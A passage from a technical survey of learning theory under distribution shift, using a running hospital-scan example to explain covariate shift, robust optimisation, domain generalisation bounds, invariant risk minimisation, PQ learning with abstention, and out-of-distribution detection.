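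If d_H and λ are both small, ordinary training is enough, and assuming covariate shift adds nothing to the guarantee. Weighting the training scans to resemble the later hospital's can help or do great harm, depending on facts that can't be learned from the data. Suppose the first hospital's densities are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Scans are normal below 85, abnormal from 85 to 95, and normal above 95, where the readings come from metal implants in healthy patients. The best single cut-off is 85, with an error of 5%. At the later hospital, all densities are above 95.

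| Later patients with densities above 95 | Error of ordinary training | Error after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| healthy, with implants | 100% | 0% |
| diseased | 0% | 100% |

Weighting keeps only the training scans above 95, which are all normal, so it returns a rule that calls everything normal. Both rows have the same training scans and the same unlabelled scans, but covariate shift holds only in the healthy case. An engineer who is sure that covariate shift holds should use the weights, but one who is unsure can't decide without finding out what is wrong with the later patients.

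A few hundred labels from the later hospital would show how well the classifier works there. If a radiologist reads 300 of the hospital's scans, chosen at random, and the classifier has made no mistakes on them, its error at that hospital is below 1% with 95% confidence. This check needs no assumption about how P and Q are related, but it assumes that the hospital's future patients will resemble the patients in the sample.

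### Distributionally robust optimisation

Engineers who know roughly how far conditions might change, but not in which direction, can try to prepare for the worst case. Distributionally robust optimisation looks for the rule whose highest error, over all distributions within a chosen distance ρ of P, is as low as possible:

$$\min_{h \in H} \;\; \max_{Q:\, D(P,Q) \leq \rho} R_Q(h).$$

If Q is within that distance, the model's error on Q is at most the worst-case value. The strength of the guarantee depends on the choice of D, since a change that is small under one distance can be large under another.

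Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a common choice. It averages the logarithm of the density ratio, so two distributions are close if they produce the same inputs in similar proportions. When D(P,Q) averages log(q/p) under Q, any Q that gives probability to inputs outside the support of P is infinitely far from P. A rule with 1% error under P can have about 8% error under some Q with a divergence of 0.1.

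Preparing for these distributions does not change which classifier is best. With the ratio bound B in place of a divergence, for example, the worst Q puts as much probability as possible on the classifier's mistakes, so the highest error is B times R_P(h), up to 100%. The classifier with the lowest error on the training distribution therefore also has the lowest worst-case error. Arjovsky reports a theorem by Hu and colleagues (2018) that extends this result to KL divergence and other f-divergences for classification. Such an assumption can still provide a guarantee, but it gives no reason to train differently.

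Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The two hospitals with odd and even densities are infinitely far apart in KL divergence, but each reading needs to move only one unit, so their inputs are within a Wasserstein distance of 1. This measure suits adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered too slightly for people to notice. Arjovsky considers the assumption well justified there and says existing training methods largely solve the problem.

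The guarantee against such attacks also assumes that f gives a slightly altered image the same label as the original. This excludes the rule that all odd densities are normal and all even ones abnormal, but the assumption can fail for a real patient whose density is just below the true cut-off.

Arjovsky's other example is a classifier that learned to recognise cows from photographs taken mostly on grass and must now recognise them on beaches. Beach and meadow photographs have very different pixels, so an assumption of a small Wasserstein distance does not cover this change. But if a tenth of the training cows were on beaches, a test set of only beach cows would have a density ratio of only about 10. By contrast, a scanner that shifts every reading slightly produces data that is close to the training data in Wasserstein distance, but the density ratio may not be finite.

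The engineers cannot determine from one hospital's training data which distance to use or how large ρ should be. Unlabelled scans from the later hospital may show that its inputs are farther from the training data than the engineers allowed for. Without such scans, the engineers have to judge from what they know about scanners and patients.

### Hospitals drawn from a common source

With data from several hospitals, the engineers can observe how conditions vary between them. Researchers call each hospital's distribution an environment or domain. If the hospitals are random draws from a larger source, the PAC argument applies to hospitals as it did to scans.

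Suppose H contains a million rules, and at least one of them has an error below 10% at every hospital. The engineers take a random sample of hospitals, collect plenty of labelled scans from each, and choose a rule with an error below 15% at every hospital in the sample. By the same calculation as for scans, a sample of 337 hospitals is enough to make it 95% likely that the chosen rule has an error below 15% at 95% or more of all hospitals.

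Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, extend this to infinite classes. Their domain shattering dimension is the size of the largest set of hospitals such that, for every subset, some rule in H clearly meets the standard at the hospitals in the subset and fails it at the rest. The number of hospitals needed is proportional to this dimension, apart from logarithmic factors. For a class of VC dimension d, the domain shattering dimension is at most a constant times d log(1/α), where α is the gap between the two error levels, here five percentage points. It can be much smaller, and it is 1 if all the hospitals are similar enough.

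The guarantee concerns the error at each hospital, which a low average can hide. Dwork and colleagues point out that a rule with an average error of 25% could be perfect at three quarters of the hospitals and wrong about every patient at the rest. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) similarly aims for a small loss of accuracy at new domains with high probability.

The engineers can test part of the assumption. If no rule meets the standard at every hospital they have sampled, then none meets it everywhere. They can also hold back a few hospitals and measure the error there. But they cannot confirm that the next hospital will come from the same source. University hospitals tend to share data more readily than rural clinics, and a random sample of university hospitals is weak evidence about rural clinics. *Rural Readiness* (2026) replaces random draws with domains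 chosen by an adversary, and derives nearly matching lower and upper bounds on the data a learner needs.

The number of hospitals can matter more than the number of scans. Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, prove a lower bound that holds even if every hospital supplies unlimited data. They compare the learner with the best possible rule for all hospitals together. For E training hospitals and k different inputs, the learner's additional error in the worst case is at least

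$$c \cdot \min\left\{\frac{k-1}{aE},\; \sqrt{\frac{k-1}{E}}\right\},$$

where c is a constant, and a is between 0 and 1. The bound applies when H can shatter the k inputs and E is at least the VC dimension.

In the cases behind this bound, hospitals can differ in how they label the same kind of scan, and the parameter *a* measures how one-sided the disagreement is. The best overall rule follows the majority of hospitals. Ten thousand scans from one hospital show only that hospital's practice, so they count as one observation. If 52% of hospitals call some shadow abnormal, it takes about 1,700 randomly chosen hospitals to identify the majority with 95% probability. When opinion is this evenly divided, halving the additional error takes four times as many hospitals. Dwork and colleagues avoid needing so many hospitals by assuming that some rule is acceptable everywhere.

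More scans from each hospital help up to a point. In *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, Zheng (2026) calculates how many scans per hospital make an upper bound on the error small. This number falls as hospitals are added, but never below a fixed minimum. A learner with fewer scans might still succeed, because the calculation relies on an upper bound. For new hospitals, the bound has an extra term for their average distance from the training hospitals, and no amount of training data can reduce this term.

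### Relations that stay the same

Instead of assuming that new hospitals resemble old ones overall, the engineers could look for particular relations that do not vary. Arjovsky illustrates this with three variables. In hospital terms, let X₁ be the amount of tissue damage, Y the severity of the illness and X₂ the dose of a drug that doctors prescribe, all measured relative to their averages. Suppose

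$$Y = X_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad X_2 = \beta Y + \text{noise},$$

where X₁ and both noise terms are independent with variance 1, and β is the hospital's prescribing policy. The task is to predict severity from damage and dose.

At a hospital with β = 10, the best rule is (X₁ + 10X₂)/101. It relies almost entirely on the dose and has a mean squared error of 0.01. At a hospital with β = −10, where doctors reduce the dose for sicker patients, the same rule has an error of 7.9. A rule that uses only tissue damage does worse at the first hospital, but its error is 1 at every hospital because it doesn't depend on how doctors set the dose.

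Suppose the training hospitals have β = 10 and β = 20. Pooling their data produces a rule that relies on the dose, because the dose is an excellent predictor at both. Minimising the larger of the two hospitals' errors also produces a rule that relies on the dose. Arjovsky proves that, under standard technical conditions, this amounts to minimising some weighted average of the errors, and every such average favours the dose. He says these methods interpolate between environments, when the task is to extrapolate beyond them.

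The two hospitals do contain a clue. The best prediction from damage alone has a slope of 1 at both. The best prediction from dose alone has a slope of about 0.10 at the first and 0.05 at the second. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky developed with three colleagues, looks for features with a stable relation of this kind. It chooses features Φ and a final rule w by solving

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to } w \text{ being the best rule on } \Phi \text{ in every training environment } e.$$

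In the example, the constraint excludes the dose and leaves tissue damage.

Stable relations are often causal. Damage causes the illness, so that relation stays the same when doctors change how they prescribe, but the relation between dose and severity depends on their decisions. Arjovsky prefers the statistical definition for images because nobody can draw a useful causal diagram of individual pixels.

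A stable relation leads to a simple guarantee. Suppose that for any value of the features, the probabilities of the correct labels differ by at most 3 percentage points between hospitals, and that the classifier's error at one training hospital is at most 5% for every value of the features. Its error at any other hospital is then at most 8%. This guarantee covers the hospital where the classifier will be used only if the 3-point limit holds there too. The engineers can test stability across the hospitals they have, but Arjovsky states that stability across all hospitals cannot be verified without further assumptions.

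The features also have to take values seen in training. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, assume that the training environments together cover every value of the causal factors, even if no single environment does. This brings back the support condition in a weaker form. It allows new backgrounds, doses and scanners at deployment but not new kinds of lung damage, so the assumption fails for COVID-19.

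### The coloured digits

The best-known test of invariant risk minimisation uses images of handwritten digits. A classifier must tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, but the experimenters flip a quarter of the labels at random, so a classifier that recognises every digit is right only 75% of the time. They then colour each image red or green so that the colour matches the label in 90% of the images in one training environment, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

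A classifier that uses colour is right 85% of the time on average in training, but only 10% of the time in the test. One that uses shape is right 75% of the time in both training environments and in the test. Invariant risk minimisation should select shape, because the relation between colour and label differs between the training environments. In the original 2019 experiment, it did far better on the test than ordinary training, which relied on colour.

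Two training environments are enough here only if a small variation in colour is a warning of a large one. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, express this condition with an expansion function s. They measure a feature's variation by how much its distribution, for a given label, changes between environments. A problem is learnable, in their sense, if every sufficiently informative feature satisfies

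$$\text{variation over all environments} \;\leq\; s(\text{variation over training environments}),$$

where s never decreases, s(0) = 0, and s(x) approaches 0 as x does. A feature that hardly varies in training can then vary only a little elsewhere. Ye and colleagues prove that the gap between the worst error over all environments and the worst error in training shrinks to zero as the variation of the learned features does, under some technical conditions.

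In the coloured digits example, colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, so its variation in training is 0.1. In the third environment it matches 10% of the time, which raises the variation over all three to 0.8. An expansion function such as s(x) = 8x is large enough for this feature. If the training figures had been 90% and 89%, s would have to turn 0.01 into 0.8, and a learner could easily mistake such a small difference for noise.

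Ye and colleagues also describe a case that no expansion function covers. In every training environment, one class always has a red background and the other a blue one, but in the other environments the colours are reversed. The training variation of colour is zero, so s(0) would have to be positive, which the definition of an expansion function does not allow. Nothing in the training data indicates whether the task is to recognise digits or colours.

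The engineers cannot estimate the expansion function from training data, because it relates environments they have seen to ones they haven't. Experience with similar problems may suggest a value, if they assume the new problem is no worse. Ye and colleagues also use their theory to choose between trained models, preferring those with high accuracy on the training environments and low variation across them. In their experiments, this method selected models with better out-of-distribution accuracy than the usual methods did.

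### Ordinary training on DomainBed

How engineers choose between models became a central issue in later tests. Most methods have settings that engineers usually adjust by comparing accuracy on held-back training data. For the coloured digits, a model that uses colour scores 85% on that data while one that uses shape scores 75%, so choosing settings this way can undo the effect of a method designed to ignore colour.

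Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) built DomainBed, a benchmark of seven image datasets for comparing methods under the same selection rules. They found that ordinary training on the pooled data, when carefully implemented, matched the best specialised methods across all the datasets. Wang and colleagues report that even the best method did no better than guessing on the coloured digits with the reversed test environment.

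Wang and colleagues blame the small number of training environments, since no DomainBed dataset has more than six. They generated more versions of the coloured digits, each with a randomly chosen correlation between colour and label, and tested on images where colour was uninformative. The table gives accuracy for three of their methods. The "worst environment" method is a form of robust optimisation that concentrates on the training environments with the highest error.

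| Training environments | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation | Worst environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 55.0% | 67.1% |
| 12 | 72.8% | 69.7% | 72.9% |
| 48 | 73.9% | 72.2% | 74.0% |
| 192 | 74.4% | 72.9% | 74.4% |

Accuracy rises towards the limit of 75% for all three, which fits the claim that more environments help. But invariant risk minimisation stays below ordinary training at every number of environments tested, so a shortage of environments cannot be the only reason for its poor results. The test was also easier than the original one, because the training environments ranged from colours that nearly always matched the label to colours that almost never did, and the test environment lay in the middle of that range. Wang and colleagues used default settings for every method, so careful tuning might narrow the differences.

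Variety among the environments can make ordinary training sufficient. In the example with drug doses, pooling equal amounts of data from hospitals with β = 10 and β = −10 cancels the relation between dose and severity. Ordinary training then returns the rule that uses only tissue damage. Zheng and Teng (2026) find that a large shift between training domains can help a learner find stable relations without a special method, which helps explain why ordinary training sometimes outperforms specialised methods. An engineer can check for variety before deployment, at least in the recorded factors.

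Other explanations concern what any method could achieve. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) compares upper bounds on the error of ordinary training with lower bounds on the error of any method. It concludes that no method can significantly outperform ordinary training in the settings it studies, which include covariate shift and domains that lie within a fixed distance of one another. *Generalization Bounds for Out-of-distribution Generalization* (ICML 2026) similarly shows that, under some conditions, minimising the average error over the training domains achieves the best possible error rate up to a logarithmic factor, without any estimate of how far the deployment distribution is from those domains. The paper offers this as an explanation of the DomainBed results and derives a no-free-lunch theorem for out-of-distribution generalisation.

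A nearly optimal error rate may still be high. If no method can guarantee less than 40% error under the stated conditions, a method that guarantees 41% is nearly optimal. These results also compare methods on the hardest problems the conditions allow. A method that uses a further fact, such as that a digit's colour is irrelevant to which digit it is, may do much better on problems where that fact holds. Arjovsky makes a similar point about ordinary training. He considers it essentially the best choice for someone who cares about average error, expects new environments to come from the same source as the old ones, and knows nothing else about the problem.

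Vuong and colleagues report that ensembles, which combine several trained networks or average the weights from different stages of training, outperform ordinary training by a large margin in practice. They attribute this to ensembles helping the network retain all the information about the label that the images contain, whereas methods that force environments to look alike can discard some of it. Retaining that information is necessary for success in every environment but not sufficient. The conditions they prove sufficient require more, for instance that the training environments cover every combination of causal and incidental factors. They accept that nobody can verify such conditions with only a few environments.

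## Guarantees for learners that may abstain or raise an alarm

If the classifier may leave some scans to a radiologist, the engineers no longer need to know how P and Q are related. Before Goldwasser and colleagues proved their guarantee for such classifiers, no guarantee allowed arbitrary P and Q, even for a class as simple as intervals. Their guarantee limits the classifier's errors at the later hospital, whichever patients arrive, but doesn't limit how often it leaves scans to a radiologist.

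### PQ learning

A selective classifier consists of a rule h and a set S of inputs on which it uses that rule. It abstains on all other inputs. Two probabilities measure its performance:

$$\mathrm{err}_Q = \Pr_{x \sim Q}[x \in S \text{ and } h(x) \neq f(x)], \qquad \mathrm{rej}_P = \Pr_{x \sim P}[x \notin S].$$

A PQ learner receives labelled scans from the first hospital and unlabelled scans from the later one. For every P, Q and target rule in H, it must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a selective classifier with err_Q + rej_P ≤ ε.

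The guarantee limits errors at the later hospital and abstentions at the earlier one because no learner can guarantee that errors and abstentions are both rare under Q. If one could, the later hospital could replace each abstention with a guess, and its total error would be at most err_Q plus the abstention rate. That would be a guarantee for a classifier that always answers, which the interval example showed to be impossible. The limit on rej_P rules out a learner that never answers.

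Abstention under Q does have a limit that depends on how much the hospitals differ. The total variation distance TV(P,Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of scans. One can draw a scan from Q by drawing one from P and replacing it with probability TV(P,Q), so

$$\mathrm{rej}_Q \leq \mathrm{rej}_P + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

If 10% of the later scans show a new disease and the rest are like the first hospital's, the classifier abstains on at most 10% + rej_P of the later scans. If the two hospitals share no kinds of scan, the distance is 1 and the classifier may abstain on every patient.

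This limit can be far too loose. Suppose densities are spread evenly from 0 to 60 at the first hospital and from 30 to 40 at the later one. The total variation distance is 83%, but no density is more than six times as common at the later hospital as at the first. By the density ratio argument, the classifier abstains at most six times as often at the later hospital.

### How Rejectron chooses when to abstain

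The algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, called Rejectron, looks for rules that fit the training data equally well but give different answers on the later scans:

1. Train a rule h in H that fits every training label.
2. Among the rules in H that agree with h on all the training scans, find the rule c that disagrees with h on the most later scans, ignoring any on which the classifier already abstains.
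3. If they disagree on at most a share ε of the later scans, stop.
4. Otherwise, abstain from now on wherever h and c disagree, and return to step 2.

The target rule f fits the training labels, so it is one of the candidates in step 2. When the algorithm stops, h therefore disagrees with f on at most a share ε of the later scans that the algorithm still answers, even though the learner doesn't know which candidate is f. The algorithm never abstains on a training scan, because h and c agree on all of them. A simple enough region that contains no training scans is likely to have low probability under P, so the algorithm rarely abstains at the first hospital.

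In the interval example, the learner saw no densities above 60 and chose an upper cut-off of 65 instead of the true 80. Suppose the later hospital sends 1,000 unlabelled scans, 700 with densities below 60 and 300 between 65 and 80. A rule with an upper cut-off of 100 also fits the training data but disagrees with h on all 300, so the classifier abstains between 65 and 100. After that, a candidate can disagree with h only on later scans very close to the lower cut-off. If ε is 2%, the algorithm stops when there are no more than 20 of these.

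If all 1,000 scans had densities between 65 and 80, the classifier would abstain on every one. Abstaining wouldn't help with the diagnosis, but without that option the classifier would have misclassified them all.

The unlabelled scans matter more if every training scan is abnormal, because the normal range could then lie in any gap between two neighbouring training densities. A learner with no information about the later patients would have to either answer "abnormal" in every gap or abstain in every gap. Answering "abnormal" would be wrong for every later patient if they all fell in the normal range. Abstaining would leave nearly every new scan unclassified, even at the first hospital.

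With 1,000 scans from each hospital, the learner can instead abstain only in gaps that contain more than 20 later scans. The normal range fits inside one gap, so the classifier makes at most 20 mistakes on the later scans. At most 47 gaps can contain that many scans. An average gap holds about 0.1% of the first hospital's patients, so abstaining in 47 gaps affects roughly 5% of those patients, or somewhat more if those gaps are wide.

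### Why the error falls with the square root of the sample size

Each round of Rejectron removes more than a share ε of the later scans, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. Each round adds about d log(n)/n to the abstention rate at the first hospital, where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of scans from each hospital. The total is about d log(n)/(εn), so a lower error rate requires more abstention. The two are equal when ε is about $\sqrt{d\log(n)/n}$. The exact theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

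$$\mathrm{err}_Q \leq 2\varepsilon^*, \quad \mathrm{rej}_P \leq \varepsilon^*, \quad \text{where} \quad \varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln(2n)}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

For intervals, with a million scans from each hospital and δ at 5%, the error is at most 3.1% and the classifier abstains on at most 1.5% of the first hospital's patients. With 10,000 scans each, the limits are 26% and 13%. A second theorem covers only the batch of later scans that the learner is given, and for 10,000 scans it limits the error to 7.6%. It holds even if an adversary who knows h chooses the whole batch.

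Ordinary PAC learning needs much less data, because its error falls in proportion to d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate, the square root of d/n, is unavoidable for some classes, however many unlabelled scans the learner has.

A small example shows why. Suppose 100 rare kinds of scan each make up one in 10,000 scans at the first hospital and 1% at the later hospital, which has no other kinds. Exactly one of the 100 is abnormal. After n = 10,000 training scans, about 37 of the kinds have not appeared. If the classifier answers "normal" for all of these, there is a 37% chance that it is wrong about 1% of the later scans, so its expected error there is 0.37%. If it abstains on them instead, it abstains on 0.37% of the first hospital's scans. Abstaining on some and answering "normal" for the rest doesn't reduce the sum of the expected error at the later hospital and the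 abstention rate at the first, which stays close to $0.37/\sqrt{n}$. If the later hospital had the same patients as the first, answering "normal" would have an expected error of only about 0.004%.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, avoid the square root by changing the goal. They charge a fixed price α for each abstention, where an error costs 1, and count only the later hospital's costs. Their learner chooses its abstentions to minimise the highest cost that any rule consistent with the training data could produce. It can calculate this cost without knowing P, Q or f. The expected cost per scan is at most

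$$\alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) + \frac{2d\log_2(3n)}{n}.$$

If an abstention counts a tenth as much as an error, the total variation distance is 10% and there are 10,000 scans from each hospital, the bound for intervals is 0.016. In the example with 100 rare kinds, the distance is 99%, so the first term alone permits abstaining on nearly every later scan.

### Tests on handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tried the idea on images of eight lower-case letters, with 56,000 training examples. They made two test sets, each half ordinary lower-case letters. The rest of the first set was capitals. For the rest of the second, they took one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies of it, slightly changing one pixel in each.

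They compared a simplified version of their method with SelectiveNet, a neural network that uses only training data to learn when to abstain. SelectiveNet had an error rate of only 0.81% on the set with capitals, but it failed on the copied mistakes because it doesn't use the test images and so cannot detect that thousands of them are nearly identical. The simplified method trains a second classifier to distinguish training images from test images and abstains on the images that look most like test images. With a suitable threshold, it had low error on the test sets and rarely abstained on ordinary letters.

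These tests illustrate the theory but do not check its guarantee, because they use a simplified, one-round method that the theorem doesn't cover. The adversary's strategy also suited a method that looks for clusters.

### What PQ learning still assumes

Like other guarantees against covariate shift, the PQ learning guarantee requires the target rule to stay the same. If radiologists change their guidelines on small nodules, the classifier will keep following the old ones.

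The target rule must also belong to H, because abstention protects only against rules that the engineers considered possible and could not distinguish. In the scanner example with odd and even densities, H contains only single cut-offs, so every rule in H that fits the training data calls all densities below 99 normal. Rejectron therefore has no reason to abstain on the later scans below 99, but if the true rule makes even densities abnormal, all its answers there are wrong.

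Even a small departure from H makes the best possible guarantee much weaker. Suppose the engineers know only that some rule in H has an error of at most η at both hospitals. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no learner can then guarantee that err_Q and rej_P are both below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$, which is 3.5% when η is 1%.

For example, suppose ten kinds of scan each make up 1% of the first hospital's scans and 10% of the later hospital's. All the training labels for these kinds are "normal", but the labels for one kind are wrong, and the classifier can't tell which. It can abstain on all ten kinds, which are 10% of the first hospital's scans, or answer "normal" and be wrong about 10% of the later hospital's scans. If labelling mistakes are instead random, with each label having less than a 50% chance of being wrong independently of the others, Rejectron still works but needs more data.

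Finally, the unlabelled scans must come from Q. Goldwasser and colleagues describe how one classifier can serve several hospitals if it learns from a pooled sample of their scans, though the learner must be more accurate for each hospital added. A hospital that contributed no scans has no guarantee. A learner that needs a batch of scans before it can choose S may also have to delay its diagnoses. A hospital could run the algorithm each night and review the day's abstentions, which might reveal a new disease even if the diagnoses come too late for some patients.

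Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that abstention can be unfair. A system trained on too few patients from some group may abstain more often on that group. In such cases, they advise collecting more representative data instead of relying on their method.

### Raising an alarm about the whole hospital

A hospital may prefer to know whether it can use the classifier at all. In testable learning with distribution shift (TDS), which Adam Klivans and colleagues introduced, the learner uses unlabelled scans to either certify a classifier or report a shift. A certified classifier labels every scan and has low error. The learner must certify a classifier if there is no shift.

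Any PQ learner can either certify a bound on its error or report a shift. Suppose its error at the later hospital is at most 3%, and it abstains on 2% of the scans there. If it guessed on those scans, its total error would be at most 5%, so it can certify that bound. If it abstains on 40% of the scans instead, it reports a shift. The hospital can measure the abstention rate without labels, and the rate is low when P and Q are the same, so the learner doesn't raise a false alarm in that case.

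A learner may raise an alarm even when its classifier would have been right. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) reports that earlier TDS algorithms could reject a hospital over a tiny difference. Those algorithms compared averages of powers and products of the measurements, which a few extreme values can dominate. If one scan in 10,000 has a reading 100 times the typical size, the average fourth power rises about ten-thousandfold.

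Goel and colleagues require only that such averages not be too much larger at the later hospital than in training. If an average is too large, they find a region where nearly all the points are outliers, remove it and check again. Their tests accept any hospital whose total variation distance from the first hospital is below a fixed multiple of ε.

### The cost of computation

The sample sizes for PQ learning don't indicate how long the computation takes. In step 2, Rejectron has to find the rule that best fits an artificial dataset, in which the training scans have h's labels and the later scans have the opposite labels. There may be no rule that fits such data well, and for many classes of rules, finding the best one is believed to take an impractical amount of time.

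*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) shows that PQ learning is exactly as hard as reliable learning, in which a learner must almost never make one kind of error, such as a false positive. The paper's algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, separates the scans that h labels normal from those it labels abnormal. Within each group, it repeatedly trains a classifier to recognise scans that clearly come from the later hospital, and abstains on those.

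They also give evidence that PQ learning is harder than PAC learning. Conjunctions, which are rules such as "large and irregular and dense", are easy to PAC-learn. But an efficient PQ learner for conjunctions would also provide an efficient PAC learner for DNF formulas, which join many conjunctions with "or". Researchers have looked for an efficient DNF learner for decades without success.

Newer algorithms avoid this difficulty by assuming that P has a known, convenient form, such as a normal distribution. Engineers can test this assumption on the training data before deployment, and Q can still be anything. For several basic classes, Goel and colleagues used this assumption to give the first PQ algorithms whose running time doesn't grow exponentially with the number of features. One of these classes is halfspaces, which divide the input space with a straight boundary.

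*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extended this to more classes. The method trains a classifier, then searches for a polynomial whose average over the inputs labelled 1 is much higher in deployment than in training. If it finds one, it abstains where the polynomial is largest and searches again. It does the same for inputs labelled 0. Each step removes a much larger share of the deployment inputs than of the training inputs, so the method rarely abstains under P.

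For DNF formulas with s conjunctions and d yes-or-no features, all equally likely to be yes or no, the running time falls from about $d^{\sqrt{s}}$ to $d^{O(\log^2 s)}$. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also limit the error when no rule in H is perfect. Take the rule in H with the lowest combined error at the two hospitals, and suppose it is wrong on 0.1% of the training scans and 1% of the later ones. If no rule does better than 0.1% in training and the classifier may abstain on 5% of the first hospital's scans, its error at the later hospital is at most

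$$1\% + \frac{0.1\% + 0.1\%}{0.05} = 5\%,$$

plus an amount that shrinks with more data. Allowing only 1% abstention would raise this to 21%.

### Stopping before an action

A system's actions can affect its later inputs, so one error can lead to others. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) applies PQ learning to a system that imitates an expert. For example, the system might learn to treat sepsis using one hospital's records of patients' conditions and the doses doctors gave. From the hospital where it will later be used, it has records of how patients' conditions changed under an expert's care, but not of the doses.

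The learner picks one policy that fits the training records and several others, called validators, that also fit them. It follows the chosen policy until any validator would act differently, then stops. This approach replaces PQ learning's requirements with two others: the learner must rarely stop in the original environment, and its costs before stopping in the new environment must barely exceed the expert's.

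A small number of validators is enough. If K validators and a challenger are drawn at random from the same distribution of policies, then by symmetry the chance that the challenger disagrees with the chosen policy strictly before any validator does is at most 1/(K + 1). With 19 validators, that is at most 5%. A standard result from game theory then shows that some way of drawing validators achieves the same bound against every possible challenger, including the expert's own policy.

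The number of validators needed does not depend on the length of a treatment or the number of possible policies. If total costs stay bounded, the number of recorded treatments needed is about log(number of policies)/ε², which also does not depend on length. Applying Rejectron separately at each of H steps would multiply this by about H². If the experts sometimes choose at random, the requirement rises to at least the order of 1/ε³.

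The guarantee covers only losses incurred before the system stops, so it is useful only where stopping is safe. A self-driving car can often pull over safely, but a patient may still need a dose after an automated dosing system stops. The guarantee also requires records of an expert who has already worked in the new environment.

When a learner makes predictions one at a time with feedback, an adversary can force unlimited mistakes on a classifier with a real-valued cut-off. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by letting the learner abstain. The adversary may insert any number of inputs among otherwise i.i.d. ones, and the learner can abstain on the inserted ones without penalty. If the learner knows the distribution of the i.i.d. inputs, its mistakes plus unnecessary abstentions over T rounds total at most a constant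 times d² log T, where d is the VC dimension of the class of classifiers.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs without having seen any

In out-of-distribution detection, a classifier must label familiar inputs correctly and flag the rest. Many practical systems try to do this after training only on familiar data. A PQ learner, by contrast, can answer for an unfamiliar input without flagging it if every rule that fits the training data gives the same answer.

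*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that no detector can approach the best possible performance in every case if familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap. For example, if one kind of scan occurs both in known diseases and in a new one, flagging it reduces the total error only if the new disease is common enough, and the training data don't show how common it is.

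Detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. Fang and colleagues show this for hypothesis classes of finite VC dimension in which, for every input, at least one rule flags it, and there is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept as familiar. For standard neural networks, they find that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital scans meet this condition because they have finitely many pixels and shades. But a detector with no further information might have to see most of the possible familiar scans before it could tell an unseen familiar one from an unfamiliar one.

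Detection becomes possible under stronger conditions. Fang and colleagues show that if there are only finitely many possible distributions of familiar data, detection is learnable if and only if, for each distribution, a single rule in H is close to optimal both on the familiar data and on every kind of unfamiliar data that might accompany it.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, let the required sample size depend on the distribution of familiar inputs. They show that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is still not enough to guarantee that detection can be learned, even when the detector can use any rule. This disproves a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. Any finite sample leaves gaps, and unfamiliar inputs could come from any of them. The table shows which further conditions help.

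| Condition on familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Learnable if the sample size may depend on the distribution? | Learnable with one sample size for all distributions? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | no | no |
| A gap wider than a known distance τ | yes | yes, if familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and one of the two has a density that changes smoothly, within known limits | yes | yes, if familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
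| No overlap, and familiar inputs fill a convex region | no, with two or more measurements | no, with two or more measurements |
| The same, and familiar inputs also have a probability density | yes | no |

With a known gap τ, the detector can flag every input farther than τ from all the training inputs. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and false alarms become rare as the training data fill the familiar region. If familiar densities lie between 0 and 60 and τ is 5, the range divides into 12 stretches of length 5. The detector never flags a familiar scan in the same stretch as a training scan. After 1,000 training scans, the expected share of familiar scans in stretches without a training scan is at most about 0.4%. With ten such measurements instead of one, there would be more than 60 billion regions to cover.

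The gap is an assumption about the deployment inputs, and the hospital could not confirm it from familiar scans. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do reasonably well because real data and the usual benchmarks have such favourable properties. Some benchmarks, for instance, use handwritten digits as familiar images and photographs of textures as unfamiliar ones. Lung damage from COVID-19 can look much like damage from other kinds of pneumonia, so the hospital could not assume a gap.

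## Does the success of large models weaken the impossibility results?

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors benefit from favourable data, and the same may be true of learning in general. One target rule on which a learner fails is enough to prove an impossibility theorem, and that rule may look nothing like the tasks people care about. Optimists point out that transformers now handle text, images and tables, which once needed separate specialised programs. They conclude that real tasks share some structure that the theorems do not assume.

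### Real data and short descriptions

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that real tasks share low Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs them, and Solomonoff induction relies on a closely related measure. Low complexity is rare, since at most one in 2⁹⁹ strings of a given length can be output by a program at least 100 bits shorter than the string. Labels from coin flips, as in Wolpert's average, are therefore almost always incompressible.

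Goldblum and colleagues prove that no short classifier can predict random labels much better than chance. For example, a classifier that takes 100,000 bits to describe will almost certainly compress a million random yes-or-no labels by at most about 10%.

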